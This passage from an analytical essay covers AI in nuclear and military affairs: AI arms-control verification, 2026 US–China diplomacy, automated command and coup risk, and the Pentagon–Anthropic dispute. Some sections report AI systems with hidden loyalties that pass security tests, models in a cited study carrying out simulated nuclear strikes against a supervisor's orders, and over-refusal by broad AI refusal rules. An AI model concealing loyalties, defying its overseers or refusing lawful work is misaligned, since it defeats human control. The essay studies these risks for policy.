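A third party could cause the false trigger on purpose. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes how a website falsely reported in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defence ministry then had time to deny the story. If a third party fed false data to an automatic launch system, there might be no time for a denial.

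### Other threats from an AI leader

A state that led in AI might not need nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue in *Standoffs* that coercion works better when the coercer could take what it wants or make resistance too painful. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they argue that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest and that using them to punish would have serious consequences for the coercer. Withholding chips or AI services would harm the leading state much less than nuclear war would, so a target has more reason to believe the threat.

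Countries have already used access to the materials and technology behind AI to coerce each other. In October 2025 China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, which chipmaking depends on. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The deal also covered other trade disputes, so it is unclear exactly what each threat achieved, but it shows that dependence can give both sides leverage. Most American chip controls differ because they aim to slow China's progress whether or not Beijing meets a particular demand.

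Threats to cut off AI models are more speculative, and their force would depend on how good the alternatives are. Suppose a country gets 100 units of benefit a year from the leading models and could get 90 from open-weight ones a few months behind. It would lose 10 units a year without access, so it should refuse any demand that would harm it more than that. If its hospitals and armed forces relied on the leading models and couldn't switch quickly, the loss could be far larger. Advanced chips have fewer substitutes, so threats to withhold them are stronger for now. But such threats also give other countries a reason to build their own chips, so later threats may be less effective.

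Cyber threats are hard to use for coercion. A target that doesn't know about a weakness in its power grid has no reason to yield, but if the attacker reveals the weakness, the target can fix it. A country that leads in AI might avoid this problem by finding flaws faster than its rivals could repair them, then demonstrating one and holding the rest in reserve. This is speculation, and players in wargames have often preferred to exploit such flaws rather than hold them back. *Out of the Loop* cites a series of games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could hack their rival's nuclear command chose to do so. In one scenario, 11–21% of the groups with that ability also launched a nuclear attack.

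A leader might also tell rivals to accept its terms now because they will get worse ones once it has superintelligence. There is no documented case of a state using a coming lead in AI this way. America's success against Japan in 1945 is a weak precedent, because America had already used the new weapon and Japan couldn't retaliate in kind. Kroenig's argument gives this threat little support, since a future lead wouldn't reduce the leader's losses in a war today. Rivals would also have to trust the leader's promises. If they didn't, the threat would give them a reason to sabotage the project while they still could.

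## Whether limits on AI can be agreed and verified

A state that can neither dominate its rivals nor frighten them into stopping can still bargain with them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles while aiming thousands of them at each other, because both stood to lose from an unrestrained race. Governments could have the same reason to limit AI, but would find it much harder to tell whether a rival was cheating.

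### When shared danger makes restraint pay

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the US–China race to AGI as a series of games. In the simplest game, the economies grow most if both countries cooperate, but each has an incentive to sabotage its rival whatever the rival does, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI with goals its makers did not intend. The two countries might then work together on nonproliferation.

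An earlier RAND model shows how large the shared danger has to be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between developing AGI cautiously and racing. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country's chance of being first drops to x. If either of them races, both pay a cost c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Racing against a cautious rival pays when

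(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 24. If c is only 10, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both then get 50, although they would have got 60 if both had been cautious. If c is 40, the country's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country is cautious | 60 | −4 |
| Country races | 44 | 20 |

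Each country now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious or races. Shared danger therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival is doing the same (24/40, the temptation to race divided by the shared loss).

Cooperation can fail even when both governments understand this. If they expect AGI to bring dominance, A might be 1,000, and the shared cost would have to exceed 294 before restraint made sense. This belief can prevent an agreement even if it is wrong. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should always be under human control, but Donald Trump had said earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from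 AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps told ABC that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes ambitious joint action very difficult.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each can punish cheating by racing from then on. This threat is strong only if both expect many more rounds. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, they can expect an average of 19 more years without it, but only one if the chance is 50%. The forecasts of November 2026 therefore weaken the case for an agreement that relies on later punishment, although they also make the shared danger more urgent.

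### Four promises

Some limits would be much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What an inspector could observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only people can order a nuclear launch | Written procedures, staffed command posts, exercises | Software that bypasses or misleads the staff |
| No weapons that choose and attack targets on their own | Numbers, size, range and radio links; records of past strikes | The software the weapons would run in a war |
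| No AI training runs above a set size | Buildings, chips, electricity use, records of computation | Undeclared sites and more efficient methods |
| No use of AI to undermine other states' deterrents | Satellites, interceptors, trials at sea | Data analysis, plans for cyberattacks, secret research |

An inspector could confirm that an officer has to turn a key before a missile launches, but that wouldn't show that the officer or the president had enough time and independent information for an effective veto. Nuclear powers are also unlikely to let rivals read their launch software, since the rivals might learn how to disable it. But a promise of human control over nuclear launch may need less checking than other limits on AI. An automatic launch system can't deter anyone if it is secret, so states have little reason to break the promise by building one. A state would be most likely to cheat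 if it expected a surprise attack to kill its leaders.

Promises about autonomous weapons are harder to check. The United Nations describes these as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A software update could quickly turn a remotely piloted drone into one, so an inspector could learn little from looking at it. An inspector who found a radio link for a human operator wouldn't know whether the drone needed it. Limits on range, explosive power or numbers would be easier to verify than limits on autonomy. Tamper-proof records could show whether an operator had approved a disputed strike, if the state handed them over.

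Large training runs leave the most physical evidence because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity and cooling. An inspector's main problem is distinguishing a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, such as answering customers' questions.

The hardest promise to verify is that a state won't use AI against other states' deterrents. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would have to believe both that the AI systems they know about cannot or will not help to attack them and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. Even honest inspections might not be enough, because an AI built for ocean science could produce a discovery that helps a navy find submarines.

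Patell and Guest also explain why a gesture of goodwill wouldn't solve this, even if it required a large sacrifice. A state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one by avoiding a preventive war, so it would be at least as willing to make the sacrifice. The loss has to fall on a state that breaks its word. They suggest, for example, that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

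This arrangement would work only if losing the chips would harm the United States more than dominance would benefit it, and if the United States couldn't take them back by force. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to accept it today. They also suggest milder measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, or giving Congress more say over a first strike. A later government could reverse these measures, but they might reassure a rival that was only slightly worried.

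### Counting chips

Verification of nuclear treaties has often depended on a simple physical measurement. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No existing detector can identify a dangerous AI model in a similar way, so most proposals start with the hardware.

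Chip accounting would have four steps:

1. Inspectors at the factory count the advanced AI chips and record an identity for each one.
2. Every owner registers where its chips are and reports any sale or move.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the register.
4. They check that registered chips, plus those that owners have scrapped, add up to what the factories made.

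Random checks work well when a violation involves many chips. If a state secretly moves 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips to a hidden site, inspectors who try to locate 300 chips picked at random from the register have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But these checks would not detect chips that were never registered because they were made in secret or before the agreement began.

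### Inspecting data centres

Satellite images and electricity records can help inspectors find large data centres. Once inside, they could count the chips and see how they are connected, since training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips. Inspectors could also compare the site's power use with the work its operator declared.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how a model was trained. Chips would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and the operator would tell inspectors what data and methods it had used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would then pick a short stretch of the training at random and repeat it. If the result didn't closely match the next saved copy, the operator's account would be false. Inspectors could do this on sealed computers at the site so that the model never left the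 building.

This method shows whether a declared training run happened as described. To rule out an undeclared run on the same chips, inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' working time.

### Building the rules into the chips

Inspectors can't watch every AI chip all the time, but a second processor installed with each chip could. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes such a "guarantee processor", which would share a secure casing with the chip. It could certify that the chip had followed the rules, or stop the chip from breaking them. If someone tried to open the casing, the device would disable itself.

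A rival would suspect a hidden back door in any processor it hadn't designed. Aarne and Petrie, who wrote the proposal, suggest fitting each device with two processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build the casing for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make the casing strong. Doubling the parts would raise costs, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase in the added cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price would be acceptable.

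Staff from each bloc would watch the factories, and laboratories would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If only one device were compromised, the chance of finding it would be 0.1%, and one might be all a thief needs to steal a powerful model. Hardware checks are therefore much better at preventing large secret training runs than at preventing theft. Patell and Guest note that the technology could take several years to develop, which may be too late for an agreement that has to start in 2027. Chips already in use would still need older kinds of inspection.

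### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can look for signs of what isn't on the register, such as an unexplained power line, a shell company buying cooling equipment, or a group of well-known engineers who have stopped publishing. Aarne and Petrie expect agencies to report suspected violations to an international body, as they do with nuclear programmes. But an agency might withhold its best evidence to protect the source.

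Whistleblowers can reveal what software is for, which satellites cannot. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case of adversaries accepting restraint because they recognized a shared danger. But the convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people after signing it. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

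An AI agreement could give employees a confidential way to contact inspectors and protect those who use it. But automation could make whistleblowers rarer. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 500 people know, there is a 63% chance that at least one will report it. If AI agents do most of the research and only 50 people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

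### What imperfect methods can do together

Together, these methods can catch most violations even if each is imperfect. Suppose that chip accounting, data-centre inspection, hardware guarantees and intelligence (including whistleblowers) each catch half of all violations, independently of the others. The chance that all four miss a violation is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so together they catch about 94%.

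In practice, the methods' failures would probably be linked. A cheat that built a hidden site with unregistered chips would avoid accounting, inspection and hardware guarantees, and if it also employed very few people, intelligence might miss it too. Suppose that a fifth of violations are invisible to all four methods for reasons like these, and that each method still catches half of all violations. Each must then catch 62.5% of the visible ones. If their failures are otherwise independent, the four together catch 98% of visible violations but only 78% of the total. That leaves 22% undetected, compared with 6% if all failures were independent.

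The earlier model shows how much this matters. Imagine a government that thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating. If inspectors find nothing, it becomes more confident in the rival:

| Methods used | Violations caught | Confidence after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 67% |
| Four, with a shared blind spot | 78% | 82% |
| Four, fully independent | 94% | 94% |

When the shared harm from racing is 40, the government needs 60% confidence to hold back, so even one mediocre method is enough. If the shared harm is 27, it needs about 89%, and only the four independent methods are enough. Verification therefore has to be better when both sides think the race is less dangerous. A government that sees AI mainly as an economic prize would want nearly perfect inspections, while one that fears a catastrophe might accept poor ones.

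More methods also bring more false alarms. If each of the four independently gives a false alarm about an honest state 5% of the time, there is about a 19% chance of at least one. An agreement would need a procedure for resolving them before either side responded by racing. Verification would also need to be quick, because proof that a rival broke the limit last year is of little use if it has already trained the model.

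### Secrecy, updates and better algorithms

Inspectors who could see everything in a data centre could also steal the model or learn how to sabotage the building, which is a serious problem for states competing to build the same technology. Inspectors can reduce this risk by asking narrower questions. The neutron detectors showed which missile was in a container without anyone having to open it, and a guarantee processor could confirm that a training run was below the limit without revealing the data or methods. Military data centres would still be difficult, because even their location or size might be secret.

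A developer can also alter a model in hours, whereas modifying a fleet of missiles takes an army months and may be visible to satellites. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests. Inspectors' approval would therefore cover only the exact version they tested. They could record a digital fingerprint of that version and check that it was still running, but they would have to repeat their tests after every update.

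Better algorithms are a problem for any limit based on computing power. In 2023 the US government required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, so a treaty with the same threshold would not have covered them.

More efficient algorithms also make cheating easier. Suppose a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips three months to train. A state with 10,000 hidden chips would need 30 months, which gives inspectors a good chance of finding the site. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, in line with one estimate cited earlier, the same site would need only five months. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection. Aarne and Petrie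 accept that technical thresholds will always be imperfect and want governments to monitor and renegotiate them.

Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear weapons changed over decades, whereas AI may advance considerably during a single negotiation. They think governments may not be ready for formal arms control and could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Most diplomacy on AI so far has consisted of such measures.

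### What governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The affirmation has no legal force and no means of verification, but it is clear, and either side can quote it back to the other.

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a way to communicate about AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*,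 note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Those details matter because a government that has just lost control of a dangerous model will be tempted to decide that the incident isn't serious enough to report.

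Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted people to "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and did not want SI to take major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI ("super intelligence") is the Trump administration's name for AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how human involvement would work.

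Bessent's wording is imprecise. He spoke of "any military decisions" in one sentence but later only of launching a "major military operation", so the limit could cover every drone strike or just the start of a war. "Involved" is also a weak standard. If a person approved the strike on the school in Minab, as David Petraeus believes, that strike would have met it. Someone who took "super intelligence" literally could also argue that the limit doesn't cover ordinary targeting software.

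On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI, so Russia still has no public commitment to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration wouldn't force anyone to comply. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, had expired in February.

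Two days later, at a conference in Geneva, the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. They were able to do so because the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons make decisions by consensus. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

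The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. They could write their own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997 after talks under the same convention disappointed them. Such a treaty could discourage some uses of autonomous weapons, but it wouldn't bind the nuclear powers that stayed out.

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The inclusion of independent checks is promising, but Britain would still have to persuade other governments to allow them.

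| Step | Binding? | Public text? | Means of checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear launch, November 2024 | No | Yes, in each government's account | None |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | No known legal obligation | Summaries only | Each side can test whether the other answers |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No known legal obligation | Bessent's description | None announced |
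| China–Russia–US declaration, November 2026 | No | Yes, but without any AI content | None |
| Geneva drafting mandate, November 2026 | Undecided for the future text | Yes, for the mandate | None yet |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Not yet agreed | Outline only | Independent checks proposed |

These steps fall well short of the agreements in the RAND models, where each country needs good reason to believe the other is holding back. None of them limits training runs or protects nuclear deterrents, and neither of the US–China promises about human control came with an announced way to check it.

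Washington and Beijing could still test the incident channel by sending practice alerts and timing the replies, which would reveal no secrets. They could also agree in advance to report certain events, such as an AI agent attacking a foreign network without orders, so that officials wouldn't have to decide during an emergency whether to admit them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish a joint text of the Shenzhen understanding that defines a "major" military action and specifies what the person involved must be able to do.

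## Who can hold those in command of military AI to account

Democratic control of military AI depends on whether a person makes the decision, whether the law authorizes that person to make it, and whether legislatures, courts and voters can learn of the decision and contest it. Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen that people should take part in major military decisions addresses only the first of these, so a general who sent armed drones to arrest a parliament would still comply with it.

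| Example | Does a person decide? | Is that person authorized? | Can others learn of it and contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general seizes the capital with drones | Yes | No | Perhaps too late to matter |
| A president orders a secret cyberattack that the law permits | Yes | Yes | Only a few legislators |
| A ship's automatic defences shoot down a missile under published rules | Only beforehand, by switching them on | Yes | Yes, if the navy releases its records |

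The ship is arguably under better democratic control than the cyberattack, even though nobody approves each shot, because the public can debate the rules and find out whether the crew followed them. Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee that the public can do either. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, for example, the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings.

### How obedient machines concentrate power

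An army turns an order such as "take this island" into thousands of smaller orders, which works only if subordinates usually obey. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, explains that this obedience has limits. Soldiers can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. They may therefore stop a criminal order from the top before it reaches most of the people who operate the weapons.

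Even a little hesitation by soldiers can matter a great deal. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the National Assembly, but many moved slowly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Within hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had met and voted to end martial law.

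Torges argues that automation removes this protection one layer of command at a time. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take orders from its crew, replacing human wingmen who might have hesitated. One layer up, a lead drone could receive an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and divide the work among a swarm. Armed forces could in principle automate the layers above that too, until a single person, or anyone who captured that person's position, controlled a whole force that carries out every order faithfully.

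The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If automation reduces the number of commanders needed to five, the chance rises to 33%, and with only one it is 80%. In practice, one officer's refusal may encourage others, but a plotter would still find it easier to persuade one person than 20.

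Torges describes three threats to such a force: outside hackers, insiders who want power, and the AI systems themselves, which might make a catastrophic mistake or pursue goals their makers did not intend. Competitive pressure to delegate could lead armed forces to expose themselves to these threats without meaning to.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), an earlier paper from Forethought, focuses on how insiders could seize power with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. These systems might pass every security test and reveal their loyalties only after an army had deployed them. A few officials could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves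 and use them to gain enough power for a coup. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

No one has staged a coup with AI-commanded forces, and the argument that someone could concerns AI more capable than any that armed forces are known to have put in command. Drones also still need people to arm, refuel and repair them, and those people can refuse. But a plotter may need to hold only a few buildings for a few days, so a small automated force near the capital could be more dangerous to a democracy than a large one on a distant border.

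### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force controlled by a few people. Torges groups their precautions into three safeguards that could also apply to military AI. The table gives familiar nuclear examples.

| Safeguard | What it does | Nuclear example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders | Codes that authenticate a launch order | A genuine order may still be criminal |
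| Containment | Limits how much of the force one compromised person or system can reach | Separate crews on separate submarines | Separate units may share a software flaw |
| Soundness of command | Checks the order itself, through a second person's consent or refusals on narrow grounds | Two officers who must act together to launch a missile | The person at the top may be exempt |

Dividing a force among several AI systems can make hackers less likely to capture most of it, but more likely to capture some of it. Suppose that one system controls an entire drone force and has a 5% chance of being captured by hackers. If five systems each control a fifth of the force, with the same independent risk, the chance that hackers capture at least three falls to about 0.1%, but the chance that they capture at least one rises to about 23%. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a fifth of the force is too weak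 to overthrow the government. If all five systems run the same software, though, one flaw could bring the risk of losing the entire force back towards 5%.

Leaders have good reason to fund integrity of command and containment, which protect their own control from hackers and faulty AI. Soundness of command limits the leaders themselves, and usually requires their agreement. American nuclear procedures fit this explanation, since the two-officer rule binds missile crews but not the president. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from Richard Nixon, whose presidency was collapsing. This may have been prudent, but Schlesinger had no clear legal authority to come between the president and the armed forces.

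A legislature could refuse to fund an automated force unless its command is sound. Leaders might accept this condition more readily before the force exists, or when they expect their opponents to inherit the force. Davidson and colleagues recommend precautions that don't depend entirely on a head of state: audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the most advanced AI, rules against misuse inside AI companies, and several independent suppliers for critical government systems.

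### Whether an AI should refuse an unlawful order

A president might order the military to arrest lawmakers before they can vote to remove him. Soldiers would have a duty to refuse if the order was manifestly unlawful, and replacing them with AI that had no such duty would take away a protection that citizens have now. An AI that had this duty might be more reliable than a soldier, because a plotter couldn't threaten its family or offer it a promotion. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that people control high-stakes systems mainly through their design, and that a well-built system can apply ethical limits more consistently than an individual under pressure. Lawmakers could debate one such limit, a rule against attacking the legislature, years before anyone was tempted to break it.

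Someone has to decide which orders a military AI should refuse as unlawful. If a company decides this during training, its engineers could overrule an elected government, and leaving the decision to generals would also weaken civilian control of the armed forces. Legality also depends on facts the AI may not have. For example, whether an attack on a bridge is lawful may depend on how much the enemy needs the bridge and who is crossing it. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the US National Defense University, asks whether such systems could apply ethical principles reliably under stress or deliberate interference, and how anyone would verify it. An enemy might stop an attack by planting false evidence that a missile battery was a hospital. Soldiers usually refuse orders individually, whereas thousands of copies of one model could all refuse at once because of the same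 mistake.

An AI that disobeys its commanders can also escalate a conflict. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 language models by Xu and colleagues, in which models carried out simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Training a model to overrule its commanders when it judges them to be wrong might encourage this kind of disobedience as well as the kind that protects a parliament.

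The breadth of the rule greatly affects how many refusals are mistaken. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and that an AI refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. It would make about 100 mistaken refusals for every correct one, and commanders would soon demand an override. Under a narrower rule that covers only flagrant cases, such as an order to fire on a legislature, the AI might refuse just 60% of unlawful orders but only one lawful order in 100,000. About six in seven refusals would then be correct.

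The system could also leave the final decision to people by pausing, recording the order and referring it to a second official, such as a judge, whom the person giving the order could not dismiss. This would be too slow against an incoming missile, but an order to arrest lawmakers can be delayed. If the system works this way and follows narrow rules that a legislature has written and published, the case for refusal is stronger than the case against it. Otherwise, the objection about civilian control is hard to answer.

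### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and an AI company fought over who should set limits on military AI. The Pentagon's January strategy required contracts to allow "any lawful use" and called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Because the Pentagon demanded only lawful uses, the dispute wasn't a pure test of refusing unlawful orders.

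Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses, and that the company refused on 26 February. Trump and Hegseth then declared it a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) notes that the war against Iran began the day after Trump's first announcement, and that American forces used Claude in it through Maven. The Pentagon had called Claude a significant risk but had given itself up to 180 days to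 remove it.

Anthropic argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide what its tools can safely do. Its officials also doubted that Claude would keep working when they needed it. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

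Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, and they reached different results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A narrower defence supply-chain law from 2011 | A broader procurement law from 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government wanted to punish criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably see Claude's restrictions as a risk |
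| Effect | Set aside that designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found no real basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), and concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance".

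Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports his concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a company that enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

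On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought in November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

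The Pentagon is right that voters didn't choose Anthropic and that commanders can't plan around a tool that might stop working. Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in a system that missions depend on. This is a good argument for buying a different model, but a much weaker one for banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. "Any lawful use" also has a weakness as a democratic standard, because the executive often interprets the law in secret. Replacing a company's limits with the government's reading of the law doesn't by itself give Congress or the public more control.

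The courts made the government explain itself, but only because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and had the money and motive to sue. Judges are also cautious during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The court agreed to hear the case quickly but didn't suspend the designation.

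### A voluntary framework with undisclosed rules

The government also gained influence over models before their release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

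There is a reasonable case for such powers, since a model that could help attackers disable a power grid may do damage before Congress can meet. But *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that, as of early November, the administration was still withholding information about the framework. Some details of the tests should stay secret because they could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. The government could still publish who decides, what standard they apply, how often they delay a model and how a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from favouritism or revenge. The 19-day withdrawal also ended long before a court would normally have reached a final judgment on it.

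### What Congress and suppliers can do

Congress can declare war, withhold funding, demand documents and write limits into law. In the Pentagon dispute, its most useful power may be to define "lawful". If a statute required a person to approve lethal attacks, a contract permitting any lawful use would already exclude attacks that no person had approved, and a supplier wouldn't have to impose the limit itself. A Pentagon directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons since 2012, but the department can rewrite its own directives.

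ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions. It argues that autonomy is most useful where communications fail and decisions must be made quickly, but that AI is also most fragile there and no person can intervene. This supports setting a limit, though commanders will want exceptions for the same reason. Such a law would mainly ensure that a person decides. Similarly, Congress's defence act for 2025 declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. Neither measure would help the public learn about a decision or contest it.

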